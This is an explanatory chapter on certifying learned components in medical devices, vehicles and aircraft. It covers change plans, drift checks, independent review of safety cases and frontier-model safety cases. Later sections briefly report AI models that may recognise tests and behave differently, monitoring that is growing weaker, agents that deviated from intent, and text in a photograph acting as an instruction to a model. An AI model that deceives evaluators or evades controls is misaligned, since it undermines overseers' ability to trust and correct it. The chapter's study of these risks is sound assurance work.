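*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed public FDA summaries for 130 medical AI devices. Of these, 126 had only retrospective studies, which test a device on existing data. The summaries for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site. Testing at several sites matters because a network can perform worse outside the hospital that supplied its training data, as the paper showed with networks that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays.

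Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024). Only 22 had a randomised trial. The other devices may still have been tested, since the FDA may have seen unpublished evidence, but a hospital choosing between two products can't examine that evidence. Recalls suggest that some problems appear early. Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

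### Agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission if a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a network often could have such an effect, so manufacturers have a reason to leave an outdated model in use. Since December 2022, US law has allowed them to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another submission.

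The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each intended change. The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their acceptance limits, and how the update reaches users. The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how several changes might interact, and how the protocol controls the risks.

Take an invented device that flags possible bleeding in brain scans of adults so that a radiologist reads those scans first. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the network on new scans from three named scanner makers, A, B and C. It must test every candidate on 600 scans with bleeding and 1,400 without, none of which the developers have seen. The first candidate gives these results:

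| Measure | Limit agreed in advance | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding found | 95% interval entirely above 90% | 564 of 600, or 94.0% (91.8–95.6) | Pass |
| Scans without bleeding left unflagged | 95% interval entirely above 88% | 1,274 of 1,400, or 91.0% (89.4–92.4) | Pass |
| Bleeding found, for each scanner maker | At least 88% | Maker C: 50 of 60, or 83.3% | Fail |

The old version found 552 of the 600 cases, so the candidate is better overall. But the candidate is worse for maker C, where the old version found 55 of 60. The manufacturer can't release the candidate under the plan or lower the limit after seeing the result. It has to find the cause, retrain and test again, preferably on fresh scans.

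Suppose the next candidate finds 57 of 60 for maker C, or 95 percent. It passes, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 86 to 98 percent, so the true figure could still be below the limit. A better plan would require more scans from each maker. The FDA reviewer should check the number of scans before accepting the plan, since nobody at the agency will review the individual update.

Using the device on children would fall outside the plan even if the network did well on their scans, because the FDA agreed to a device for adults. Letting the device rule out bleeding without a radiologist would also fall outside the plan. Either change would introduce hazards that the original impact assessment did not consider, so the manufacturer would need a new submission.

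### The EU AI Act's duties for products

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, design for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. Before sale, they must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the rules.

Who carries out the assessment depends on the use. Some medical devices already need review by a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess products. Under the 2024 text, the notified body checks the AI requirements for these devices in the same review. The supplier of a safety component for an electricity grid assesses its own system. That is a light check for equipment whose failure could black out a city, and a grid operator would be wise to ask for an independent review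 in its contract.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for those products. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed treating medical devices in a similar way, so their manufacturers should check the current law before planning an assessment.

High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and recognise substantial modifications. Providers and users must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months would be too short in the earlier example, where a labelling fault was reported after eight months.

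Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a system continues learning after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption is the Act's version of the FDA's plan.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in power grids, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of harmonised standards. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation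 only that October. Until the Commission lists the relevant standards, a provider must justify its own interpretation of requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy.

### Detecting drift

Approval covers a component in the conditions its developer studied, but those conditions can change while the component stays the same, which is called drift. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or delivery robots, which a car's detector has never encountered, may appear on the streets. Runtime monitors that examine one input at a time can miss gradual drift.

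Operators can look for drift in the inputs or in the errors. To check the inputs, they compare recent data with the data used for approval, using the same measures of mismatch that developers apply to training sets. This is quick because the recent data doesn't need to be labelled. But the comparison can flag harmless changes in the images and miss harmful ones that don't affect the measured properties.

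Counting errors is more direct but slower, because someone has to establish the right answer. Suppose a hospital confirms 20 cases of bleeding a month and the device normally misses 8 percent. After three months, the hospital has 60 cases and expects about five misses. If it raises an alarm at nine or more misses, a device that hasn't changed will trigger a false alarm about 5 percent of the time. If the miss rate has doubled to 16 percent, the hospital has a 64 percent chance of noticing, so it will often overlook a serious deterioration for a whole quarter.

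Ten hospitals of that size would collect 60 cases in about nine days. The manufacturer should therefore pool their results, but also check each hospital separately, because the pooled results could hide a problem with one hospital's scanner. Staff also have to look for misses among scans that the device did not flag, because checking only flagged scans would make the device appear never to miss anything.

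### Deciding which evidence an update invalidates

When drift or a fault makes an update necessary, engineers need to know how much of the safety case still holds. They start with the changed item and follow the links upwards to every claim that depends on it. The table shows this process for a car's pedestrian detector.

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
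| Retrain on more data of the same kind | Hazard analysis; component requirements | Data checks; all performance tests and proofs; joint tests with the monitor |
| Store the weights less precisely | Data checks; hazard analysis | Tests, proofs and timing on the vehicle's computer |
| Fit a different camera | Most of the hazard analysis | Evidence that the data match the camera; performance tests; simulator comparison; monitor limits |
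| Allow driving at night | Daytime results, if the model is unchanged | Hazard analysis; domain description; night data and tests; fallback |
| Raise the monitor's alarm threshold | Tests of the detector alone | Joint tests; rates of missed errors and false alarms |

Changes to the monitor are easy to underestimate because they may let more of the detector's errors reach the brakes without changing the detector's file or test scores.

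In countries that approve vehicle types, UN Regulation No. 156 already requires manufacturers to run an audited process for software updates. Before each update, they must check whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the approval authority must extend the approval before the update is released. Assessors have reason to examine the record of this decision, because a manufacturer in a hurry has an incentive to classify a change as minor.

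Retesting should compare the old and new versions on the same inputs. Suppose the old detector makes 200 errors on 10,000 scenes and the new one makes 180, with 100 errors common to both. The update has then corrected 100 errors and introduced 80. The net improvement of 20 could easily be due to chance, but the 80 scenes that the old version handled correctly need individual review. If several of them show a child close to the car, the developer should reject the update even though it makes fewer errors overall.

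### Releasing in stages and rolling back

Even thorough retesting can miss a fault, so a careful operator exposes few people to a new version at first. The operator can begin in shadow mode, in which the new version processes live inputs but the old one controls the vehicle or supplies the diagnosis. This shows where the two versions disagree without adding risk. Shadow mode can't fully test a driving system, because the new version might have steered into a situation that the old one avoided.

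The operator then releases the update to a small part of the fleet. This stage will usually produce too few crashes to judge the update by. At Waymo's recent rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a stage of one million miles would probably have none or one, and even none would be consistent with a rate more than four times as high. Operators therefore need to watch more frequent events, such as hard braking, near misses and monitor alarms. They also have to show that these events predict crashes, because an update could reduce hard braking by making the car brake too late.

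In a staged release, the conditions for each stage matter as much as its size. If the first vehicles drive only in Phoenix in summer, a successful stage is little evidence that they can handle rain in San Francisco. The operator should decide in advance what limits will stop the release and give someone outside the product team the authority to apply them.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works only if the operator has kept the complete old configuration, including maps, calibration files and monitor limits, and has tested the switch back. For example, an old model may be unable to read a new map format. A car should change versions only while parked. A hospital should be able to identify the patients whose scans the withdrawn version processed, so that doctors can reread those scans.

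The old version may also be unsafe. If the update corrected a security flaw, an attacker could try to make vehicles reinstall the vulnerable file, which still has a valid signature. The update service should therefore keep a list of acceptable versions and remove any with a known dangerous fault. When no acceptable version remains, the operator has to restrict or stop the vehicles' service until a corrected version has passed its tests.

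## Reviewing a safety case independently

Someone has to accept or reject a safety case, whether it supports a first release or an update. This reviewer usually knows the system less well than the people who wrote the case and has less time, but can still review it effectively if they start with the checks most likely to change the decision.

### An order of work

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried a structured review on a published safety case for a language model. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found serious gaps very early, and they say reviewers in close contact with a developer could reject such a case at that point and ask for the missing information. The order below therefore starts with the grounds for rejection that are quickest to find.

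1. Check that the system described is the one deployed. Compare the hash of the installed model with the one in the case, then compare the sensors, monitor limits and operating domain. If they differ, the evidence may belong to another system.
2. Test the scope of the top claim. It should specify the harm, the acceptable rate, the environment and how long the claim remains valid. Barrett and colleagues had to supply their own definition of "severe harm", and they could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or also the tools connected to it.
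3. Trace the weakest branch to raw evidence. Choose the branch before reading the developer's own view of which is weakest, and follow it to test logs and images rather than summaries.
4. Look for missing hazards. Each reviewer should list hazards alone before seeing the developer's list or discussing it with colleagues, because people who have read a list tend to think within it.
5. Reproduce one result that would reverse the decision if it were wrong. Run the archived model on the stored test data and count the errors again. Then check the result against the limit in the written requirement, since the SMIRK team's results used a looser one.
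6. Record the conditions of acceptance. Each one needs a measurable limit, a responsible person and an event that ends it. For a pedestrian detector, one might read: "Daylight only. The fleet manager disables the function at dusk. Acceptance ends when the model file changes."

Reviewers can't check everything, and random checks easily miss isolated faults. Suppose a case cites 100 test reports and five are wrong. A reviewer who opens ten at random finds at least one of the five with probability

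$$1-\binom{95}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 0.42.$$

Random checks are good at exposing widespread carelessness, but to find a single error that matters, it is better to check the reports that would have the most serious consequences if they were wrong.

Barrett and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases against deployment, a practice they recommend. They were less enthusiastic about formally scoring how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim. The two reviewers who tried scoring found it made them think harder, but they could not use the results directly.

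### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most probably reached a hot-air duct. Both the duct and the refuelling equipment were old modifications, and the Nimrod's recent safety case should have identified the danger.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the official inquiry's account of who wrote the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems, the aircraft's design authority, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

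Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork instead of a search for ways the aircraft could catch fire.

When BAE Systems presented its work as finished in 2004, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. For many hazards, it had written only that further work was needed. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports, and the ministry's team then closed the remaining hazards on weak grounds. The safety case listed a fuel leak near the duct as improbable, although the fleet had dozens of fuel leaks a year. A reviewer who compared that one rating with the maintenance records would have had reason to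 reject the case.

In *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's response, which accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations. They included a new approach to safety cases and an independent military airworthiness authority.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

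Boeing employees had made many of the safety findings on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, examined this arrangement and found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that those it did assign had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did the certification work, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

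According to Reuters, the panel also found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but not every safety document reflected the change. Some reviewers therefore assessed a weaker system than the one Boeing installed.

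Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within about four seconds. Its simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the false sensor reading behind it, so the test pilots did not face the simultaneous warnings that the crews in the accidents did. In a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. An outside reviewer with access to the raw test records could have found this result, which contradicted Boeing's assumption.

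### Which lessons apply to learned components

A good safety record can make reviewers lenient about a learned component, as it did with the Nimrod, even if most of that record comes from earlier versions. Reviewers may also assess a version that retraining has already replaced, much as they assessed an outdated version of MCAS. Where a safety case relies on a driver, pilot or doctor to catch errors, trials should test that person with the misleading displays and alarms that a real failure would produce.

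The accidents are a poorer guide to how a reviewer finds the fault. An engineer could find the Nimrod's fire risk by checking where the fuel pipes and the hot duct ran. A specialist could read the rules for MCAS and see that one bad sensor would trigger it. Nobody can read a network's weights this way, so reviewers have to find more of the faults by testing. However, they can rerun a network on thousands of images with little effort, whereas nobody could test a Nimrod by starting fires in flight. Reviewers should therefore insist on having the model and its test data, not just a report about them.

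### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her central objection is that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. She proposes that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe, the attitude that Barrett and colleagues adopted.

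The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* makes a related criticism, describing a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments and spend little time making the system safe. It says the Nimrod inquiry named safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But the inquiry also called the safety case the best opportunity to find the design flaws, and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. The accident is therefore strong evidence only against careless safety cases.

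Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They reject some other objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) is more pessimistic and reports research indicating that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

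Another reply is that other forms of certification have the same problem. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias was such a serious problem, the engineers to whom aviation regulators delegate approvals did not suffer badly from it. That example is less reassuring since the 737 MAX accidents, because delegated engineers turned out to be under pressure from their employer. The accidents still support Ladkin's broader point, because the MAX went through conventional certification. Abandoning safety cases would therefore not remove the incentive to find a product safe.

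Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected this idea. Changing the name would probably have achieved little without someone whose job was to attack the argument, as reviewers do when they search for defeaters and write counter-cases.

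There is little evidence on whether safety cases work. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) describes interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found the cases useful for communicating about safety and managing safety problems. They also complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced staff. The interviews recorded the opinions of a few people who use the method and did not measure its effect on accident rates. Habli and colleagues point out that researchers have not established the effectiveness of most other safety activities either.

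Researchers could test whether writing a safety case helps teams find hazards. They could plant known hazards in a design, ask some teams to write a safety case and others to spend the same time on ordinary hazard analysis, and count how many hazards each group finds. This might be more informative than comparing accident rates between industries, which would not show whether safety cases improve safety because industries that use them differ from others in many other ways.

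### Who should do the review?

An assessor's independence depends on more than who pays. The table compares common arrangements, though contracts and national laws vary.

| Assessor | Paid by | Access | Free to publish? | Can refuse approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's staff with delegated authority | Maker | Full | No | Yes, but their employer may press them not to |
| Adviser hired by the buyer | Buyer | Set by contract | Rarely | No |
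| EU notified body | Manufacturer | Technical documents and audits | Very little | Yes |
| Regulator | Taxpayers or industry fees | Can demand evidence | Within confidentiality rules | Yes |
| Accident inquiry | Government | Usually wide | Usually | No |
| Outside researchers | Their own funders | Mostly public documents | Yes | No |

Having an assessor paid by someone other than the developer is little protection if the assessor does not do the work. QinetiQ's client was the Ministry of Defence, not the company whose work it was checking, yet it endorsed reports it had not read. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it had too few informed specialists to know when to refuse. Barrett and colleagues were free to criticise and publish, but the developer gave them only a clarification before they started and comments on a draft near the end. They had to guess at parts of the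 system that an assessor with full access could have examined.

For a component that could kill people, the assessor who can refuse approval should also have access to the raw evidence and enough staff to examine it. Someone outside the developer's organization should pay the assessor, or at least control the appointment, so that the developer can't replace an assessor who asks difficult questions. If commercial secrecy prevents full publication, the assessor can still publish the conclusion, the conditions and a list of what the developer withheld.

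### Can language models draft or criticise a safety case?

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so developers have a reason to automate writing and reviewing them. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works on using LLMs for this for NASA and concluded that none had shown it to be effective. Several tested whether a model could reproduce published examples, which it might already have seen in training.

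The most informative test since then has been of hazard analysis. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 scenarios, from industrial car projects, in which a vehicle accelerates or applies torque unintentionally. For 1,000 of these, they had nine models describe the hazard and rate its risk. The models identified the people at risk well, but the best model scored only 0.26 out of 1 for its risk ratings, on a measure that weights every risk class equally. Two engineers who reviewed the reference answers agreed with each other about 90 percent of the time.

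The direction of the errors is more worrying than the score, because across all nine models, 14.9 percent of the scenarios that needed special safety measures were rated as needing none. When Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0 percent, so a reviewer should not treat a detailed rationale as a sign of accuracy. The models included GPT-5.5, and newer ones may do better.

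Models can also produce complete arguments. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) used one to write 70 security cases for a wildfire monitoring system from the maker's documents. Of the 356 items of evidence, 49 (13.8 percent) had no link to any document. The researchers did not check whether the documents linked to the other 307 supported the claims, so the true error rate could be much higher.

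The links between claims are another weak point. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared two sets of cases written by GPT-4o with human-written versions. It matched 75 and 99 percent of the elements in the human-written versions, but the links between matched elements agreed much less well, scoring 0.50 and 0.18 out of 1. The match percentages may overstate how well GPT-4o did. The method pairs elements one to one without requiring close similarity, so a model can score well by writing enough elements.

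Results for machine criticism are harder to interpret because experts disagree about what good criticism is. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of 171 machine-written defeaters. The experts' agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained software to rate defeaters, using those on which the experts had agreed. It scored 0.84 out of 1, but that doesn't show it can settle the disputed cases.

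In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write 960 reviews of four assurance cases. The models' average ratings looked similar, but their agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, with agreement scores between −0.16 and 0.15. Some reviews contained invented problems or generic advice. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist but not replace human reviewers.

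How people use a model may matter as much as its error rate. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who start from a machine draft spend their time checking what it contains and search less for what it omits. With invented numbers, suppose a person working alone finds 70 percent of the hazards and a model independently finds 50 percent. Together they find

$$1-(1-0.7)(1-0.5)=0.85,$$

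or 85 percent. If reading the draft first reduces the person's share to 40 percent, the total falls to 70 percent, and the model has added nothing. Siddique's argument is mainly theoretical, but the precaution is cheap. People should finish their own hazard list first, then ask the model what they have missed.

A model can also write a safety case so fluent that readers don't notice how little they understand it. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) proposes that each person involved in the decision write down what they understand about the system, so that others can challenge it. The statement by the person accepting the case should explain in their own words why the case's weakest branch holds and what evidence would make them withdraw approval.

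## Assuring a general-purpose model used as a component

The evidence a reviewer checks is much harder to produce when the learned component is a general-purpose model, such as a large language model or a multimodal model that also accepts images. The model's developer did not train it for one task, and the organisation that builds it into a product usually rents access to it from a supplier. Suppose an aircraft maintenance company wants to use such a model to draft inspection checklists, answer mechanics' questions about photographs of engines, and reschedule inspections.

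### Which steps weaken

The first difficulty is defining the operating domain. Engineers could divide the airport sign reader's domain into cells by airport, weather and distance, but questions in ordinary language have no such parameters. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$ different 20-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but nobody can list the ones that matter. The company can define part of the domain by accepting only an engine type, a part number and one photograph, but text visible in the photograph may still act as an instruction to the model.

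Learning assurance requires access to the model's training data, which suppliers rarely disclose. Open-ended outputs also make testing harder, because two correct answers may share few words, and a mostly correct answer may omit a critical warning. Testers therefore have to define errors, such as a wrong tightening torque, by their consequences. If the model must give the torque as a number and cite the manual page, ordinary software can check the answer.

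Evidence about a model may no longer hold after its supplier updates it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers may change a model without notice, so its users can't freeze the version they assessed. Supporting a claim that a model gives at most one dangerous answer in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. If an expert needs two minutes to grade each answer, grading takes 1,000 hours, and the trials have to be repeated after an update.

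Besides fixing the version by contract, the company could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers and check the hash of the weights file. Checking the hash would confirm which model is running, but not what its developer trained it on.

### A tool whose output people check

A general-purpose model is easiest to justify as an offline tool. EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. When the outputs are fully verified, the evidence can cover the verification instead of the model, so undisclosed data and supplier updates matter much less.

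This works well when there is something definite to check the output against. If a model writes a data conversion program, engineers can review and test it against its requirements as they would a colleague's work. If it writes a formal proof, a proof checker can confirm each step. But checking every item on a list of hazards can't reveal a missing one.

Reading through a draft also verifies it only partly. Suppose a checklist has 400 steps, the model gets one step in 200 wrong, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors. About 18 percent of checklists will still contain an error. If the reviewer grows complacent after many good drafts and catches only 60 percent, about 55 percent will. The company should measure the catch rate by planting known errors. A second language model is doubtful as an independent check, because both models may have learned the same mistake.

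### An adviser to an operator

When a mechanic acts on the model's answer, the evidence has to cover the mechanic and the model together. EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The company should test mechanics as it would other human supervisors, by running trials with unannounced errors and counting how often they follow the wrong advice.

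Comparing mechanics' work with and without the model is reasonable, but small improvements are hard to demonstrate. Suppose mechanics make a dangerous error in one task in 1,000 without the model and one in 1,500 with it. A trial would need about 118,000 tasks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The company could need fewer tasks if it over-represented difficult ones and weighted the results afterwards.

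If the hazard is modest, good results on a narrow set of questions could be enough, provided the mechanic can see the cited manual page and has time to read it. They would not be enough if the mechanic could not detect a wrong answer, because the model's answer would then determine the decision.

### An agent that acts

An agent that reschedules inspections can act on a mistake before anyone notices it, so the most convincing safety evidence is that its mistakes can't cause serious harm. For example, conventional software could let the agent move an inspection earlier but never past its legal deadline. Engineers can verify that the software enforces this rule without knowing anything about the model. They also have to examine combinations of permitted actions, because an agent that moved every inspection to the same week could ground much of the fleet.

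If nobody can define limits within which every action is tolerable, the case has to rely on the model's behaviour or on a monitor that can interpret what the agent is doing. Neither is currently strong enough for a severe hazard. Developers typically use one advanced model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

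### A worked case without right answers

Lee and colleagues propose a more systematic way to write such cases. They reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring in service. Their method sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types, then combines them into four reusable patterns for hazards discovered through testing, tasks with no known right answers, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on thresholds.

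Lee and colleagues use the example of a government system for scoring companies' bids for contracts. Two people used to score each bid independently, and OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. Since no bid has a definitively correct score, they claim only that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 percent of the time, and pairs of one human and the model 2.8 percent. The team had set a limit of 5 percent, and they conclude with 95 percent confidence that the new process meets this limit and that the government can safely adopt it.

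The numbers don't clearly support that conclusion. If each bid counts once, 2.8 percent is between five and six bids. A process whose true rate was exactly 5 percent would produce five or fewer inconsistent bids about 6 percent of the time, and six or fewer about 12 percent of the time, so the result falls just short of 95 percent confidence. Several scores per bid could make the estimate more precise, but Lee and colleagues give no interval. The limit is also higher than the human rate, so a process worse than the old one could pass.

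A more basic problem is that consistent judgements can still be wrong. If the model and the human reviewer both rate well-written bids above sound ones, they will agree on the wrong winner. For the maintenance company, agreement between a model and a mechanic would be weak evidence when their answers can be checked against the manual.

### Safety cases for the model itself

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, must instead determine whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe in any of its uses. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out four kinds of argument about this in *Safety Cases* (2024).

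| Argument | Claim | Typical evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe | Tests of dangerous skills | A more capable model, or tests that missed a skill |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent one | Attempts to defeat the safeguards | A way round them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but won't | Tests of behaviour; study of its internal workings | Different behaviour outside tests |
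| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model safe | The advisers' past accuracy | Errors that the advisers share |

AISI researchers helped develop several of these arguments in more detail. In a 2024 template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to assist cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues identify ways a model could help an attacker, choose test tasks to represent each one, and use the model's failures on those tasks as evidence. Such failures show inability only if the testers gave the model suitable tools and enough attempts. A 2025 example on misuse estimates the remaining risk by measuring how much effort people need to evade a model's safeguards. Another 2025 sketch bases its argument for trustworthiness on training a model through debates in which AI systems expose flaws in each other's answers. This argument also requires showing that the model stays honest after deployment.

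Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies similar reasoning to real models. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not discovered is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four grounds:

- experience with its earlier models
- experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour
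- the particular training that the current models received
- the results of its alignment assessment, which tests how the models behave

Anthropic draws a conclusion of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each ground. Together the grounds can justify greater confidence, but only to the extent that they don't share a weakness. If models behave well because they recognise tests, both the alignment assessment and the good record of earlier models become less convincing. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

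According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A safeguard named in a safety case therefore needs to be checked in operation, like a monitor on an aircraft.

An integrator can't simply reuse the developer's safety case. A model with a low risk of causing a catastrophe could still misread one torque value in a hundred, so the maintenance company still needs its own hazard analysis and tests.

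### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic claimed. The reviewers agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards or alignment training. In the terms of the 2024 paper, they mostly accepted an inability argument, which could fail for the next model.

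They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude from the public evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither.

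METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions.

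### Auditors without an agreed standard

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Their role is to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei wants every frontier AI company to do the same, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes embed in banks.

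Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but this provides little evidence about risk if the tests are unreliable.

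Authority is another concern. Gyges argued in September that METR was too small and too closely connected to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority it granted. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to its employees', and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them. Better access answers only part of this objection. METR can publish criticism, but unlike an aviation regulator, it can't refuse approval.

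### Do aerospace methods transfer?

The argument for applying aviation's approach to general-purpose models is that regulators approve a system for a stated function in stated conditions, and engineers limit the effects of its failures. A component therefore doesn't have to be harmless in every possible use. A language model that can only move inspections to earlier dates can meet these requirements even if nobody understands its weights.

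The argument against applying established assurance methods to a general-purpose model is that its hazards are open-ended. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover such a model's capabilities after training, whereas a conventional hazard analysis starts from functions engineers have specified. AISI points to recent incidents, including one in its own testing, in which agents did not behave as intended. Aviation's numerical limits don't transfer easily either. Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from a known accident rate, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and there is no obvious equivalent of the flight hour for expressing the risk.

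The objection is persuasive for claims about a model across all its uses, but much weaker for a system that gives the model little authority. In practice, the dividing line is whether engineers can list every harmful thing the whole system can do. They usually can't complete that list if the system has internet access or permission to run arbitrary programs.

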